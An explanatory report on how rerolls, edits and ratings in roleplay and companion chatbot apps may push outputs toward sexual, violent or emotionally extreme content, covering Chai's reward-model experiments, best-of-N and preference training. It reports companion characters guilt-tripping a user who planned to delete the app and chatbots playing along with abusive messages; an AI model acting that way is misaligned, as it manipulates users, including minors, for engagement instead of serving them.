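# How rerolling and rating select roleplay outputs toward sexual and extreme content

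## What rerolls and ratings are, and what escalation means

A roleplay app lets a person play out a story with a fictional character whose lines a language model writes. Companion apps do much the same but sell the character as a friend or partner. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) defines a companion chatbot by its persistent character and by a relationship that continues between sessions, unlike an ordinary assistant, which has a task to finish. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of five companion apps, cites counts of 16 active apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025.

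Four products illustrate the range. AI Dungeon, made by Latitude, is a text adventure in which the player types an action or a line of speech and the model narrates what happens next. Chai hosts chat characters, and its developer, Chai Research, reported in 2023 that it served over 70 million replies a day. Meta offers AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind them. Character.AI, which former Google researchers founded in 2021, lets users build characters and publish them for others to chat with. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and kept the platform running while it sought a buyer, according to its notice *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)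 reports that a bidder has since won the auction for the app and its 21 million user accounts at $24.7 million. A court hearing is still to come.

### Why the same message gets different replies

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software uses a random number to pick one, as Latitude's *All About AI Model Settings* explains to players. Replies from Meta's characters average roughly 50 to 65 tokens, each picked this way. Each pick depends on the ones before it, so one different word early on can change the rest of the reply.

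Sampling settings affect how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Suppose that after "She draws her" the model gives "sword" a probability of 70%, "breath" 20% and "curtains" 10%. Lowering the temperature favors the likeliest tokens, and raising it evens out the probabilities. At 0.8, often the default in AI Dungeon, "curtains" falls to about 7%; at 1.2 it rises to about 13%. Another setting, top-K, keeps only the K likeliest tokens, so if K is 2, the model never picks "curtains".

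Rerolling means asking the model for another reply to the same message. Each reply is a candidate, a new draw from the same distribution. If each reply has a one in twenty chance of being sexually explicit, the tenth reroll has the same chance, but by then the user has seen more of what the model can produce and can choose among the candidates.

### What the user does, and what a click can mean

AI Dungeon's reroll button is called Retry. Pressing it repeatedly builds what Latitude's *How to Play AI Dungeon* calls a "Retry Stack", from which the player picks one version. SillyTavern is a chat interface that users connect to a model of their choice, and its manual, *Chatting*, calls the same action a swipe. The kept reply is the version from which the user continues. Both programs also let users rewrite the model's text by hand. A rating is a more explicit judgement, such as the stars in Chai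 or a thumbs up on one of Meta's characters.

Rerolls are far more common than ratings. On Chai, users rerolled around 20% of replies, edited 3% and rated 1%. With about 11 replies in an average conversation, users made roughly two rerolls per conversation and one rating every nine conversations.

A rating also differs from a reroll in that it applies to a single reply, whereas keeping a reply after rerolling shows only that the user preferred it to the other candidates. The kept reply may just be the least bad of four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training models from people's judgements, makes the same point about preference data in general, where the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives shown.

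The log doesn't record why a user rerolled, either. Chai Research interprets a reroll as a sign that the reply was bad, and an edit as a sign of real frustration. But people also reroll out of curiosity, because the character forgot a name, or because the scene was too tame or not tame enough.

### Reward models, best-of-N and fine-tuning

A developer can label each of these clicks good or bad and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the labels from the text. Given a conversation and a candidate reply, the reward model returns a number that estimates how well users will receive the reply, even if no user has ever seen it. A drawback, which Lambert describes as compression, is that many separate reasons for liking a reply end up in one score.

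In best-of-N, the app generates N candidate replies, scores them all with the reward model and shows the user only the highest-scoring one. This needs no further training of the language model, but any mistakes in the scoring carry over to the choice of reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) adds that a larger N may make this worse, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include replies that score well because of the reward model's errors.

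Fine-tuning changes the language model itself by training it further on selected examples, which makes it more likely to produce similar text. In one common version, rejection sampling, the developer generates candidate responses to many prompts, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, and trains the language model to imitate them. In the successful cases Lambert describes, developers generated 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt.

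### Selection in a chat and selection through training

People often confuse two different processes. The first takes place inside one conversation. When a user discards three candidates and continues from the fourth, the fourth becomes part of the text the model uses to compute its next reply. Nie and colleagues observe that models strongly mimic the style of earlier turns, so keeping a lurid reply makes another one more likely. The model itself does not change, so anyone who starts a new chat with the same character, including the same user, gets replies drawn from the same probabilities as before.

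The second process is training. The developer collects labels from many conversations and uses them to alter a model, and the result reaches all users, including those who have never rerolled anything. Best-of-N counts as part of this process when the developer trained the reward model on users' labels, as Chai did. The language model doesn't change, but past users' choices determine which of its candidate responses a new user sees.

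A click in a chat does not necessarily help train a model. Lambert notes that some applications train future models on users' preferences while others use them only to compare models. AI Dungeon occasionally asks players who opt in to the setting described in Latitude's *What is “Improve the AI”?* to choose the best of several replies, and the company logs their data to evaluate and improve its models. Pressing Retry is a separate action. Other companies are vaguer about how they use chats. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu, an app built around anime characters, promises in its payment terms that subscribers will help improve its language models, but does not explain what happens to the chats of people who do not subscribe.

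Nie and colleagues list rerolling among the behaviours they observed in Meta's users, and they trained models to predict several user signals. They relied on two, a thumbs up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used these only to help choose examples for fine-tuning. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgements. Meta's users therefore influenced later models, but there is no evidence here that their rerolls did.

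### Intensity, escalation and the selection gradient

Intensity is how sexually explicit, violent or emotionally extreme a reply is. These are three separate scales, and a reply can be high on one and at zero on the others. For example, when Rauh and colleagues told a character in the companion app Nomi that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, the character begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. The reply was emotionally intense but not sexual or violent. A finding about sexual content therefore may not apply to violence.

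Escalation is a rise in intensity above what the model would have produced in the same situation without selection. A baseline is needed because stories also intensify on their own. A model trained on novels will write the battle in a war story whether or not anyone rerolls. To measure escalation within a chat, one would run the same conversation many times, always accepting the first reply, and compare the results with the chat in which the user rerolled. These runs have to start from the first message, because by the thirtieth turn the text already reflects 29 earlier choices. For selection through training, the baseline is the model before the developer trained it on the labels, given the same prompts.

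The selection gradient is how strongly, and in which direction, users' choices shift a trait of the outputs. One measures it from the covariance between the trait and being kept. For example, if half of 100 candidate replies have an intensity of 2 on a ten-point scale and half have 6, the average is 4. If users keep 20% of the mild replies and 30% of the intense ones, they keep 10 mild and 15 intense replies, with an average of 4.4. The shift of 0.4 equals the covariance between intensity and being kept (0.1) divided by the overall share kept (0.25). Biologists, from whom the term comes, also divide by the trait's variance, which turns the figure into a slope without changing its sign.

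A modest difference in what users keep is therefore enough to produce a gradient, even if most users don't prefer intense replies. Users can also push intensity up without choosing on it, if they keep intense replies because those replies are longer or more attentive to their last message. The gradient can also run toward less intensity, as it would if most users rerolled to get rid of flirtation they hadn't invited.

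### When intense output counts as a failure

Many adults want consensual adult fiction, and an app that offers explicit scenes isn't failing when it writes one for an adult who asks. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, users describe wanting anything from a partner who looks after them to explicitly sexual storylines, and some value being able to explore particular sexual interests.

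Outputs can escalate beyond what the user asked for or beyond what the developer intended, and the same reply can be acceptable by one standard but not the other. A Character.AI spokesperson told 404 Media in 2024 that the platform did not support erotic roleplay and never would. Some of the Reddit users in the study had such scenes there anyway and shared them happily, so the replies that failed by the developer's standard met the users' own. Replies can also go beyond what the user asked for. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, cautions that Character.AI's characters sometimes use suggestive or inappropriate language without any prompting.

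Some intense content does not result from selection. On Linky, another of the five apps they evaluated, Rauh and colleagues recorded 24 instances of erotic or objectifying material, compared with none on Replika. The material began to appear before they had told the app which gender they wanted to chat with, and much of it was artwork and character profiles. If a new Linky user sees more of it than they asked for, as may well happen, a product decision is a likelier cause than anyone's rerolls.

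The word "adult" also matters, because matching a minor's request doesn't make a reply acceptable. Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

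### Three explanations of escalation

If selection does raise intensity, there are three possible explanations. One is a minority of users, here called seekers, who reroll to get more intense replies. They may click far more than everyone else, in which case a developer who counts every click equally gives their preferences far more weight than other users'. The low rate of rating on Chai is consistent with this, since a small and unusual group could supply much of that 1%, though we can't tell from the figure who did the rating.

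Another explanation is the filter, the system that blocks or replaces replies judged to break the app's content rules. It changes both which candidates users can keep and why they reroll. One user quoted by 404 Media, who had no interest in sexual roleplay, complained that the filter kept getting in the way and that a character from a fighting game would no longer fight. If such users reroll bland replacements until a livelier reply gets through, the log records a preference for bolder text that the filter helped create.

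The last explanation is the feedback signal. Even ordinary users on an unfiltered app may produce labels that favour intensity, because a click measures something other than whether the reply was what the person wanted. Nie and colleagues found a version of this problem. The ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses of the app, such as romantic roleplay and image generation, so a reward model could score well by detecting the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. They report that this made the signals unsafe to optimise directly, but not that it made Meta's characters more romantic.

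The three explanations need different tests. If seekers are responsible, giving each user equal weight should shrink the gradient. If the filter is responsible, the gradient should differ between filtered and unfiltered versions of the same app. If the gradient remains after both changes, that suggests the signal is responsible. All three explanations can be true at once, and the effects can reinforce one another. On a filtered app, the filter blocks seekers most often, so they reroll more and contribute a larger share of the labels.

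## How rerolling raises intensity within a single conversation

A user can make a chat more explicit or more violent using only the reroll button. The user has a threshold in mind, perhaps a vague one, and draws candidates until one passes it. If a share p of the candidates would pass, the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A user who never gave up would need 1/p draws on average.

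In a hypothetical case, 5% of the replies a character could give at some point are explicit enough for the user (p = 0.05). Someone who accepts the first reply gets an explicit enough one 5% of the time. Ten draws produce at least one 40% of the time, and a user who keeps rerolling until one appears needs 20 draws on average. The table shows the chance of success for this and two other values of p.

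| Share of candidates that pass (p) | 1 draw | 3 draws | 10 draws | 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 80% | 99% |

The same figures apply to a user who collects ten candidates and then picks the most intense. In 40% of cases, the pick comes from the most intense 5% of what the model would write.

The effect is large only for users who reroll many times, and most don't. Chai users averaged about two rerolls per conversation. A user who used both on the same message would have three draws, which at p = 5% means a 14% chance.

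### What happens after the user keeps a reply

Keeping an explicit reply also improves the odds on the next turn. Suppose it raises p from 5% to 15% (again an invented figure). At least one of ten draws would then succeed about 80% of the time, without any further training of the model.

This example compares two users over several turns, assuming that only the latest reply affects p. Ana accepts every first reply. Ben rerolls until he gets an explicit reply, up to ten draws per turn, and keeps the tenth if none is explicit. Ana's chance of getting an explicit reply is 5% on the first turn and 5.5% on the second, and it never passes 5.6%. Ben's chance is 40% on the first turn, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, and it levels off at about 67%. The model and the carry-over are the same in both chats, but carry-over adds less than one percentage point for Ana because she rarely has an explicit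 reply to carry over.

This calculation keeps Ben's threshold fixed. If he got used to explicit replies and began to want something stronger, p would fall again and he would need more draws to get it. Intensity could then keep rising, but none of the studies discussed below measured whether users' thresholds rise.

### Why the next reply resembles the last

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) attributes this resemblance to the model's training. The model learned from human writing, so the most likely continuation is one that fits the style and events of the text so far. If the last reply described a wound in detail, it established a detailed style and left an injured character whom later replies have to account for. As the conversation grows, it extends or overwrites the short character description that opened the chat, so users can change a character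 without meaning to.

Shanahan and colleagues compare roleplay with a language model to a game of 20 questions. A model that plays the answerer doesn't choose an object at the start. Each answer only rules out the objects that contradict it, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, the model may name a different object that fits all the same answers. A roleplay character isn't fixed at the start either. Early in a story, a gruff bodyguard might turn out to be shy, loyal or brutal, but once the user keeps a reply in which he breaks someone's arm, most of the gentle versions no longer fit. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models in commercial apps may keep fewer versions of a character possible.

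Latitude's *AI Dungeon Guidebook* advises players to retry or edit bad outputs so that the AI has good patterns to copy.

There is some measurement of how strong the carry-over is. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the beginnings of passages, some toxic and some not, and used an automatic classifier to score what the models wrote next. The basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, produced toxic text after 99% of the toxic openings and 20% of the others. For the version that Meta had tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 63% and 2.6%. Tuning made toxic text rarer in both cases, but it also made the opening matter more: a toxic opening multiplied the rate by about 5 in the basic model and by about 24 in the tuned one. (The paper describes these percentages as average scores, but some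 exceed the maximum scores it reports, so they are more likely the share of openings that led to toxic text.)

Zhang and colleagues read a selection of the most toxic outputs and found that the type of content usually carried over, so sexual openings led to sexual continuations, but the severity followed no consistent pattern. If roleplay works the same way, carry-over better explains why a scene stays explicit than why it becomes more explicit. The increase would have to come mostly from the user's choices. But the test used short fragments that its designers picked because they tend to provoke toxic text, and none resembled a long story with a character.

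A kept explicit reply may also lead the user to write an explicit message, which the model may then match. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, used 707 everyday conversations between two people in which sixteen models had taken over one speaker's turns. On average, every model's replies were closer to the other person's last message, in wording and in meaning, than the original human replies were. In all eight pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version stayed closer in meaning than its untuned counterpart. These results make it plausible that a model would match a user's intensity, but the study didn't test this because it measured only similarity, in ordinary conversations.

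### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The formula assumes that draws are independent and have the same p, but neither is guaranteed. An undated help page, AI Dungeon's *How are AI responses generated?*, explains that the server ranks several responses, returns the best and often stores the others as Retry options. A player who presses Retry may therefore see lower-ranked responses from the first batch. If the ranking penalised intense text, these retries would be more intense than the first reply even before the player chose among them, and if it favoured intense text, they would be tamer.

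The value of p also varies between characters and scenes. Suppose half of all scenes can't produce an explicit reply and p is 10% in the other half. The average is still 5%, but the chance of getting at least one explicit reply in ten draws falls from 40% to 33%. A user who has failed ten times is probably in a scene where further rerolls are useless.

A platform can also limit n, the number of replies a user can draw. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in March that Character.AI had begun to cap daily swipes for some free users, who could get more with an in-app currency, while subscribers kept unlimited swipes. The company cited infrastructure costs. Users claimed that the cap applied across all their chats, and many put it at ten swipes a day, which nobody had confirmed. If that figure is right, a free user could spend a whole day's swipes looking for one rare reply. A subscriber who makes 30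 draws has a 79% chance of getting a reply that turns up 5% of the time. A cap of this kind therefore concentrates persistent rerolling among people who pay.

### Editing the reply

Rerolling can find only what the model already produces reasonably often. If one reply in a thousand would satisfy the user, ten tries have about a 1% chance of producing one. Editing is a stronger form of the same choice because the user can write the reply they want instead of waiting for the model to produce it. In AI Dungeon, a player can click on a block of the AI's text, rewrite it and press Continue, and the model continues from the rewritten version as if it had produced those words itself.

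Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, studied how people steer characters on Character.AI. They collected 22,374 posts and comments from its Reddit forum, from October 2022 to March 2025, and used a language model to sort them by theme. About 6% concerned ways of training a character to behave as the user wanted. One user said that a nearly right reply was worth editing, because a slight edit toward the desired response should bring the next reply closer to it. This suggests a combined method of rerolling until a reply is close and then rewriting the rest. Another user described swiping, deleting messages and editing out an unwanted word until the bot stopped using it.

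Everything these two users describe could happen through the context alone, although users call it "training". Others said that their own writing had the same effect, and that someone who answers in single sentences will get single sentences back. Ma and colleagues report what users believe and didn't test whether these methods work. Users also often make the edits to fix problems other than intensity, such as a character who keeps calling a male persona "she".

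One user instead struggled to keep a hostile character from turning nice. When the user switched the story to another character's point of view, the AI's replies stopped reflecting earlier events, so the user had to write a reminder summary every four messages. The influence of kept text can therefore fade, and it doesn't make every story steadily more intense.

Users can also go back more than one reply. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that a suitable interface lets them return to an earlier point in a conversation and either generate a new reply or change their own message. Users who do this choose between whole stretches of story, and can redo a scene that turned dull ten messages earlier.

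### What records of real chats show

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) examined how companion chatbots respond, turn by turn, to sexual, violent and abusive messages. The study used more than 30,000 screenshots of chats that users posted to Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A vision model converted them to text with about 90% accuracy. The median screenshot shows five turns. People post the exchanges they find funny or shocking, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that extreme ones are overrepresented. About 9% of the screenshots came from three forums named for explicit or unfiltered chat.

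They ran each turn through OpenAI's moderation tool, which gives scores from 0 to 1 for sexual content, violence, harassment and self-harm. They counted any score above 0.5 as extreme, and 26.78% of the dialogues contained at least one. But the score estimates the probability that a text belongs to a category, not how intense it is, so a consensual sex scene between adults could easily pass 0.5. In one of their examples of violence, the user claims to have murdered the character's family and the character calls the user a monster. The 26.78% is best read as the share of posted screenshots with some sexual, violent, abusive or self-harm content, not as a measure of how many companion chats go wrong.

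To see how chatbots respond to such messages, Chu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the replies into five types. It classed 60–70% of the replies to sexual and violent messages as playing along, and about 45% of the replies to harassment. Refusals and deflections were each below 10%, except when the subject was self-harm. Two people labelled 100 of the replies by hand. Their agreement score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model's accuracy was 61.3%. At that accuracy, the range of 45–70% is a rough indication that playing along is common.

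Chu and colleagues conclude that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges and that chatbots catch up only in later turns, but their counts support this less strongly than their wording suggests. In the first turn, 674 users and 383 chatbots had their first sexual spike. In the second turn, chatbots led by 458 to 295, and over four turns the totals were almost equal, at 1,268 for users and 1,262 for chatbots. For violence, chatbots led overall by 1,909 to 1,476. A chatbot that follows its user one turn later would produce this pattern, but so might a chatbot that often introduces the harmful content itself. The first turn in a screenshot is also only where the user cropped it, so the exchange may have turned sexual long before.

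The clearer evidence that chatbots follow users is that when a user's message scored higher for sexual content, the reply tended to score higher too, by about 0.2 for each full point. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar link in complete logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do so within its next three messages. However, most of these chats were with ChatGPT, the users were far from typical, and romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations whether the user or the chatbot is leading.

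Neither study recorded rerolls, and a screenshot shows only the reply the user kept. If a chatbot played along with 30% of sexual messages and users generated up to three replies to get one that did, 66% of the screenshots would show it playing along, which is within the range that Chu and colleagues report. Some of the compliance in their data could therefore come from users' selection, but it is impossible to tell how much without the discarded replies.

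### When rerolling lowers intensity

A user who wants less intensity can apply the same stopping rule, rerolling until a reply contains no unwanted advance. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* quotes Character.AI users who were annoyed at how readily characters turned to romance and sex. One user complimented a character once and immediately received a marriage proposal. This user wanted the character to fall in love, but more slowly. Others were disturbed by flirtation in stories about parents and children.

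Carry-over helps these users too. Discarding an advance removes it from the context, whereas keeping it and having their own character object leaves the subject there. Ma and colleagues quote a user who recommended telling the bot to stop and then deleting that message so that the story still reads smoothly. The milder reply that the instruction produced can stay in the context and influence later replies.

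It is unclear which direction is more common. In the Reddit posts that *Caught in a Mafia Romance* analyzes, complaints about too little sexual content far outnumbered complaints about too much. But Character.AI restricts such content, and users of an unrestricted app might complain more often about too much.

The number of rerolls is also a poor guide to how many users want explicit content. If 30% of candidates contain an unwanted advance, a user who rejects them all needs an average of 1.4 draws per message, or less than half a reroll. A user looking for the explicit 5% needs an average of 20 draws, or 19 rerolls. If both kinds of user were equally common and equally persistent, nearly all the rerolls in the app's log would come from those looking for explicit content.

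## How rerolls and ratings become a training signal

A reroll in one person's chat affects someone else's only if the developer records it and trains a model on the record. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) was the first detailed public account of a roleplay app, Chai, doing this. The aim was to make people chat for longer and come back more often, and the tests measured whether they did.

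### From chat log to reward model

The language model was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been fine-tuned on novels and other literature. Irvine and colleagues had found that fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made the replies bland. Fiction contains many fights, quarrels and love scenes, so Chai's replies may have been more dramatic than a general chatbot's even before any user feedback.

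The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations from the app's logs. Each was one row and ended with a chatbot reply, so a chat with 11 replies supplied 11 rows. Each row also recorded how many more messages the user sent, whether they rerolled the reply and, in the few cases where they gave one, their star rating.

The next step was to turn these records into labels. Call the label y, with 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one, and take reply number i in a conversation of L replies. Irvine and colleagues tried three rules:

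- Continuation: y = 1 if i ≤ L − K, otherwise 0. The user has to send at least K more messages, so the last K replies before the user leaves count as bad.
- No reroll: y = 1 if the user never rerolled the reply, otherwise 0.
- Rating: y = 1 if the user gave the reply at least S stars out of four, otherwise 0.

Suppose a user rerolls the third reply of a chat and leaves after the eleventh. With K = 2, the continuation rule marks replies 10 and 11 as bad, even if the user left for a reason unrelated to the chat. The no-reroll rule marks only the discarded third reply as bad. Irvine and colleagues also combined the two rules, counting a reply as good only if it passed both. The discarded reply and the last two would then all count as bad.

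The reward model was GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, adapted to output a score instead of text. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-J. The score estimates the probability that y = 1, given the reply and the conversation before it. In most of the tests, the reward model received only the last 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. If a user had established much earlier that two characters were siblings, the score for a flirtatious reply couldn't reflect this unless someone had mentioned it again recently.

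Chai then applied best-of-N, usually with N = 4, so GPT-J wrote four candidates for GPT-2 to score. Compared with four candidates, eight made conversations 6.9% longer and sixteen made them 13.6% longer, but each doubling also doubled the computation needed to generate a reply. Irvine and colleagues also found that deliberately adding one second to the waiting time made conversations 3% shorter, and they settled on four candidates.

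A reward model trained on users' clicks in chats with one language model could also lengthen conversations with another. Irvine and colleagues tried their reward model on Pygmalion, a different fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Conversations were 16% longer than Chai's baseline with Pygmalion alone and 54% longer with the reward model added.

### The thirty-day test

To compare the labels, Irvine and colleagues divided new users into four groups and followed them for thirty days. One group used the chatbot without a reward model, and each of the others used it with a reward model trained on a different label. The table gives the changes relative to the group without a reward model. Retention is the share of users who were still active on day 30.

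| Label | Conversation length | Share of replies rerolled | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not reroll | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If users had rerolled 20% of replies without a reward model, a fall of 8% would leave them rerolling 18.4%.

The no-reroll label doubled the gain in retention but barely lengthened conversations. The combined label did best on retention, but its lead over the no-reroll label could be chance because each retention figure has an error of about 4.5 percentage points.

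The middle column is harder to explain, because the reward model trained to avoid rerolls reduced them slightly less than the one trained to keep the conversation going. Perhaps both labels mostly taught the reward models to reject obviously bad replies, which lead people to reroll or leave. That would explain why rerolling fell by similar amounts, but not why retention differed so much, which Irvine and colleagues don't explain.

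Using ten times as many labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added about 5. This gives a company with a large app good reason to record as many clicks as it can.

### Why star ratings added little

Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies, and users rated 1%. If both figures come from the same period, users answered about one request in five. Of their ratings, 84.3% were four stars (the maximum), 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one.

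Irvine and colleagues trained three reward models on these ratings, each with a different pass mark. The model with a two-star pass mark lengthened conversations by 8.7%, and the one with a three-star pass mark lengthened them by 9.8%. With a four-star pass mark, the gain was 1.24%, plus or minus 2.47 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

About 15.5% of ratings fell below four stars and only 1.6% fell below two, so the four-star model had far more bad examples to learn from, and a shortage of them can't explain its weak result. The difference between a three-star reply and a four-star one seems to have little to do with whether people keep talking. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding the worst replies matters more than seeking out the best.

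This is weak evidence against the simple explanation that users give top marks to the most extreme replies and the app then serves more of them. The test measured only conversation length, and a four-star reward model could have changed the content of the replies considerably without changing how long people stayed.

### What a reroll label leaves out

Irvine and colleagues assume that a user who rerolls a reply found it neither satisfactory nor engaging. The log doesn't record why the user rerolled, so a reroll out of curiosity also counts as dissatisfaction. In an app that lets users return to an earlier candidate, a curious user might look at three alternatives and then continue from the first reply. Chai's rule would still count that reply as bad, even though the user kept it.

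Users with opposite tastes can produce the same label. Suppose a character kisses the user's character. One user discards the reply and keeps a version in which the two undress. Another discards it and keeps a version in which they go on talking about horses. The kiss reply gets a 0 both times. Each kept reply gets a 1, so the log contains some information about what these users wanted, but the labels no longer connect each kept reply to the one it replaced.

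Chai uses absolute labels, which mark each reply as good or bad by itself. This causes another problem when people reroll more in some scenes than in others. In the invented figures below, users keep intense replies more often than mild ones in both kinds of scene, but they are much pickier in erotic scenes, where most of the intense replies occur.

| | Mild replies kept | Intense replies kept |
|---|---|---|
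| Ordinary scenes | 810 of 900 (90%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Erotic scenes | 40 of 100 (40%) | 540 of 900 (60%) |
| All scenes | 850 of 1,000 (85%) | 635 of 1,000 (64%) |

Combined across scenes, the figures make intense replies look unpopular, even though users preferred them in every scene. A reward model that ignored the scene would therefore learn to score them lower. Chai's reward model took the recent conversation as input, so it could have learned to account for the scene, but how well it did so is unknown. The bias can also favor intense replies if users are pickiest in scenes where most replies are mild.

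The continuation label is also ambiguous for sexual content. An explicit reply might keep someone in the chat, or it might give them what they came for, so they close the app. In the second case, the label would count against the explicit reply and in favour of the flirtation that led to it.

Irvine and colleagues never measured how sexual or violent the replies were, with or without a reward model. Their experiment shows that users' clicks can change what other users see, but not that the clicks made the replies more intense. They published the conversations and labels, so it should be possible to score the replies for sexual and violent content and check whether users rerolled the milder ones more often in comparable scenes. This would directly estimate how strongly rerolling selected for such content on Chai in 2023.

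### Comparing kept and discarded replies

A developer can instead use pairwise labels, which compare the kept reply with each candidate the user discarded for the same message. The first user above preferred a reply with undressing to one with a kiss, and the second preferred one with horses to one with a kiss. Because both replies in a pair answer the same message, it no longer matters that people are pickier in some scenes than others.

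The usual way to turn such comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF Book's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* describes as the backbone of reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same message, the probability that people prefer A is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The probability that a user picks one reply over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scored reply 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the choices in the log as closely as possible. If users pick the more intense reply in 60% of pairs that are otherwise alike, the best fit scores that reply about 0.4 higher.

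Best-of-N can turn this small lead into a larger change in what people see, but the size of the change depends heavily on what else the reward model scores. Suppose that 5% of candidates are intense and that the reward model scores replies only on intensity. Users then see an intense reply whenever the batch contains one, which happens 19% of the time with four candidates and 56% with sixteen. Real reward models also respond to other qualities, which dilutes the effect. If those qualities made the scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, the share of intense replies would rise from 5% to only about 7% with four candidates and 9% with sixteen.

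There is one public claim from inside a roleplay company about what pairwise choices favour. In an early 2025 interview, published as Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp said that users' preferences correlated to a surprising degree with content that wasn't family-friendly, and that training any language model to swear would make it 20% funnier in a comparison of two replies. He saw this as a problem because a developer could mistake a superficial change for better quality. He gave no data, and his example was swearing rather than sexual or violent content. Still, this is the kind of bias one would expect if users' choices between two replies rewarded intensity.

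Pairwise labels taken from rerolls have their own bias, because they overrepresent users who reroll often. A user who accepts the first reply supplies no pairs, while a user who discards 19 replies and keeps the twentieth supplies 19, all won by the same reply. Under Chai's absolute rule, the first user would have contributed one positive label. A developer who switches to pairs therefore gets a clearer record of what rerollers want but loses the evidence that other users were satisfied.

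*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, an undated page by engineers who don't name their app, describes training of this kind. When a user swipes and then chooses a reply, the developer learns which reply the user preferred. The engineers use these choices for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly, without a reward model, to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. They also reuse the choices as a reward in later training. They report hundreds of billions of tokens of swipe and vote data a day, but warn that users' preferences are noisy and need heavy filtering first. The choice of filter could matter a great deal. If it removes users who reroll dozens of times, for example, it removes many of the people looking for rare, intense replies.

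### Chai after the 2023 experiment

In a blog post on the same system, Chai Research reported about 14 million rerolls a day. The company sampled 170 million rows from different dates and models, and again found that a label combining rerolls with the end of the conversation worked best.

Edits are the most precise record of what users want, but each row in this dataset held only the model's reply and whether the user had edited it, not what the user wrote instead. An edit that turned a kiss into a sex scene would be recorded the same way as one that did the reverse.

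By the time of the 2025 interview, Chai was generating 16 candidates for each reply, up from four in the thirty-day test. Beauchamp said the app showed each reply all at once rather than word by word because the reward model had to score all 16 before the user saw any. His example of a simple reward model was one that predicts whether the user will respond.

Chai had also begun to use ratings to choose between whole language models. Outside developers could submit a model, and the app would show it to about 5,000 users, who rated it. Chai said in *Introducing*, an announcement from about 2024, that it had shown users more than 7,000 models in 12 months. According to Beauchamp, this system cut the time to evaluate a model from 30 days to about three hours. But in the thirty-day test, the label that most increased conversation length helped retention least, so a signal collected in hours won't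 necessarily identify the model people still want to use a month later.

More recent announcements describe changes to the language model itself. In a June 2025 press release, CHAI (2025) lists DPO and several related methods alongside best-of-N and says all of them use real human preference signals. CHAI's *AI Post Training*, on the company's news page, announces longer reinforcement learning on a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model than GPT-J. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make its high-scoring replies more likely. Neither announcement specifies whether the signals are rerolls, votes or something else. Chai's use of rerolls to choose among candidate replies in 2023 is therefore well documented, but its use of them in the later training of the language model is only probable.

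The continuation signal, at least, seems to have visibly affected style. VoiceRank's summary of a sponsored podcast with Chai's team describes a discussion of how a model trained for engagement starts ending every message with a question. Questions are an easy way to get a response, and they needn't make the content more intense.

### What other apps have disclosed

Sources on Character.AI discuss feedback in general terms but give no specifics about rerolls. *Investing in Character.AI* (2023), by a16z, a venture capital firm that backed the company, predicts success for companies that feed users' engagement back into their models. This is an investor's view of a business opportunity, not a description of how Character.AI trained its models. Statsig, which sells software for running experiments, describes the company as relying on user feedback and experiments to guide development. That could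 mean comparing two versions of the product without training a model on users' clicks.

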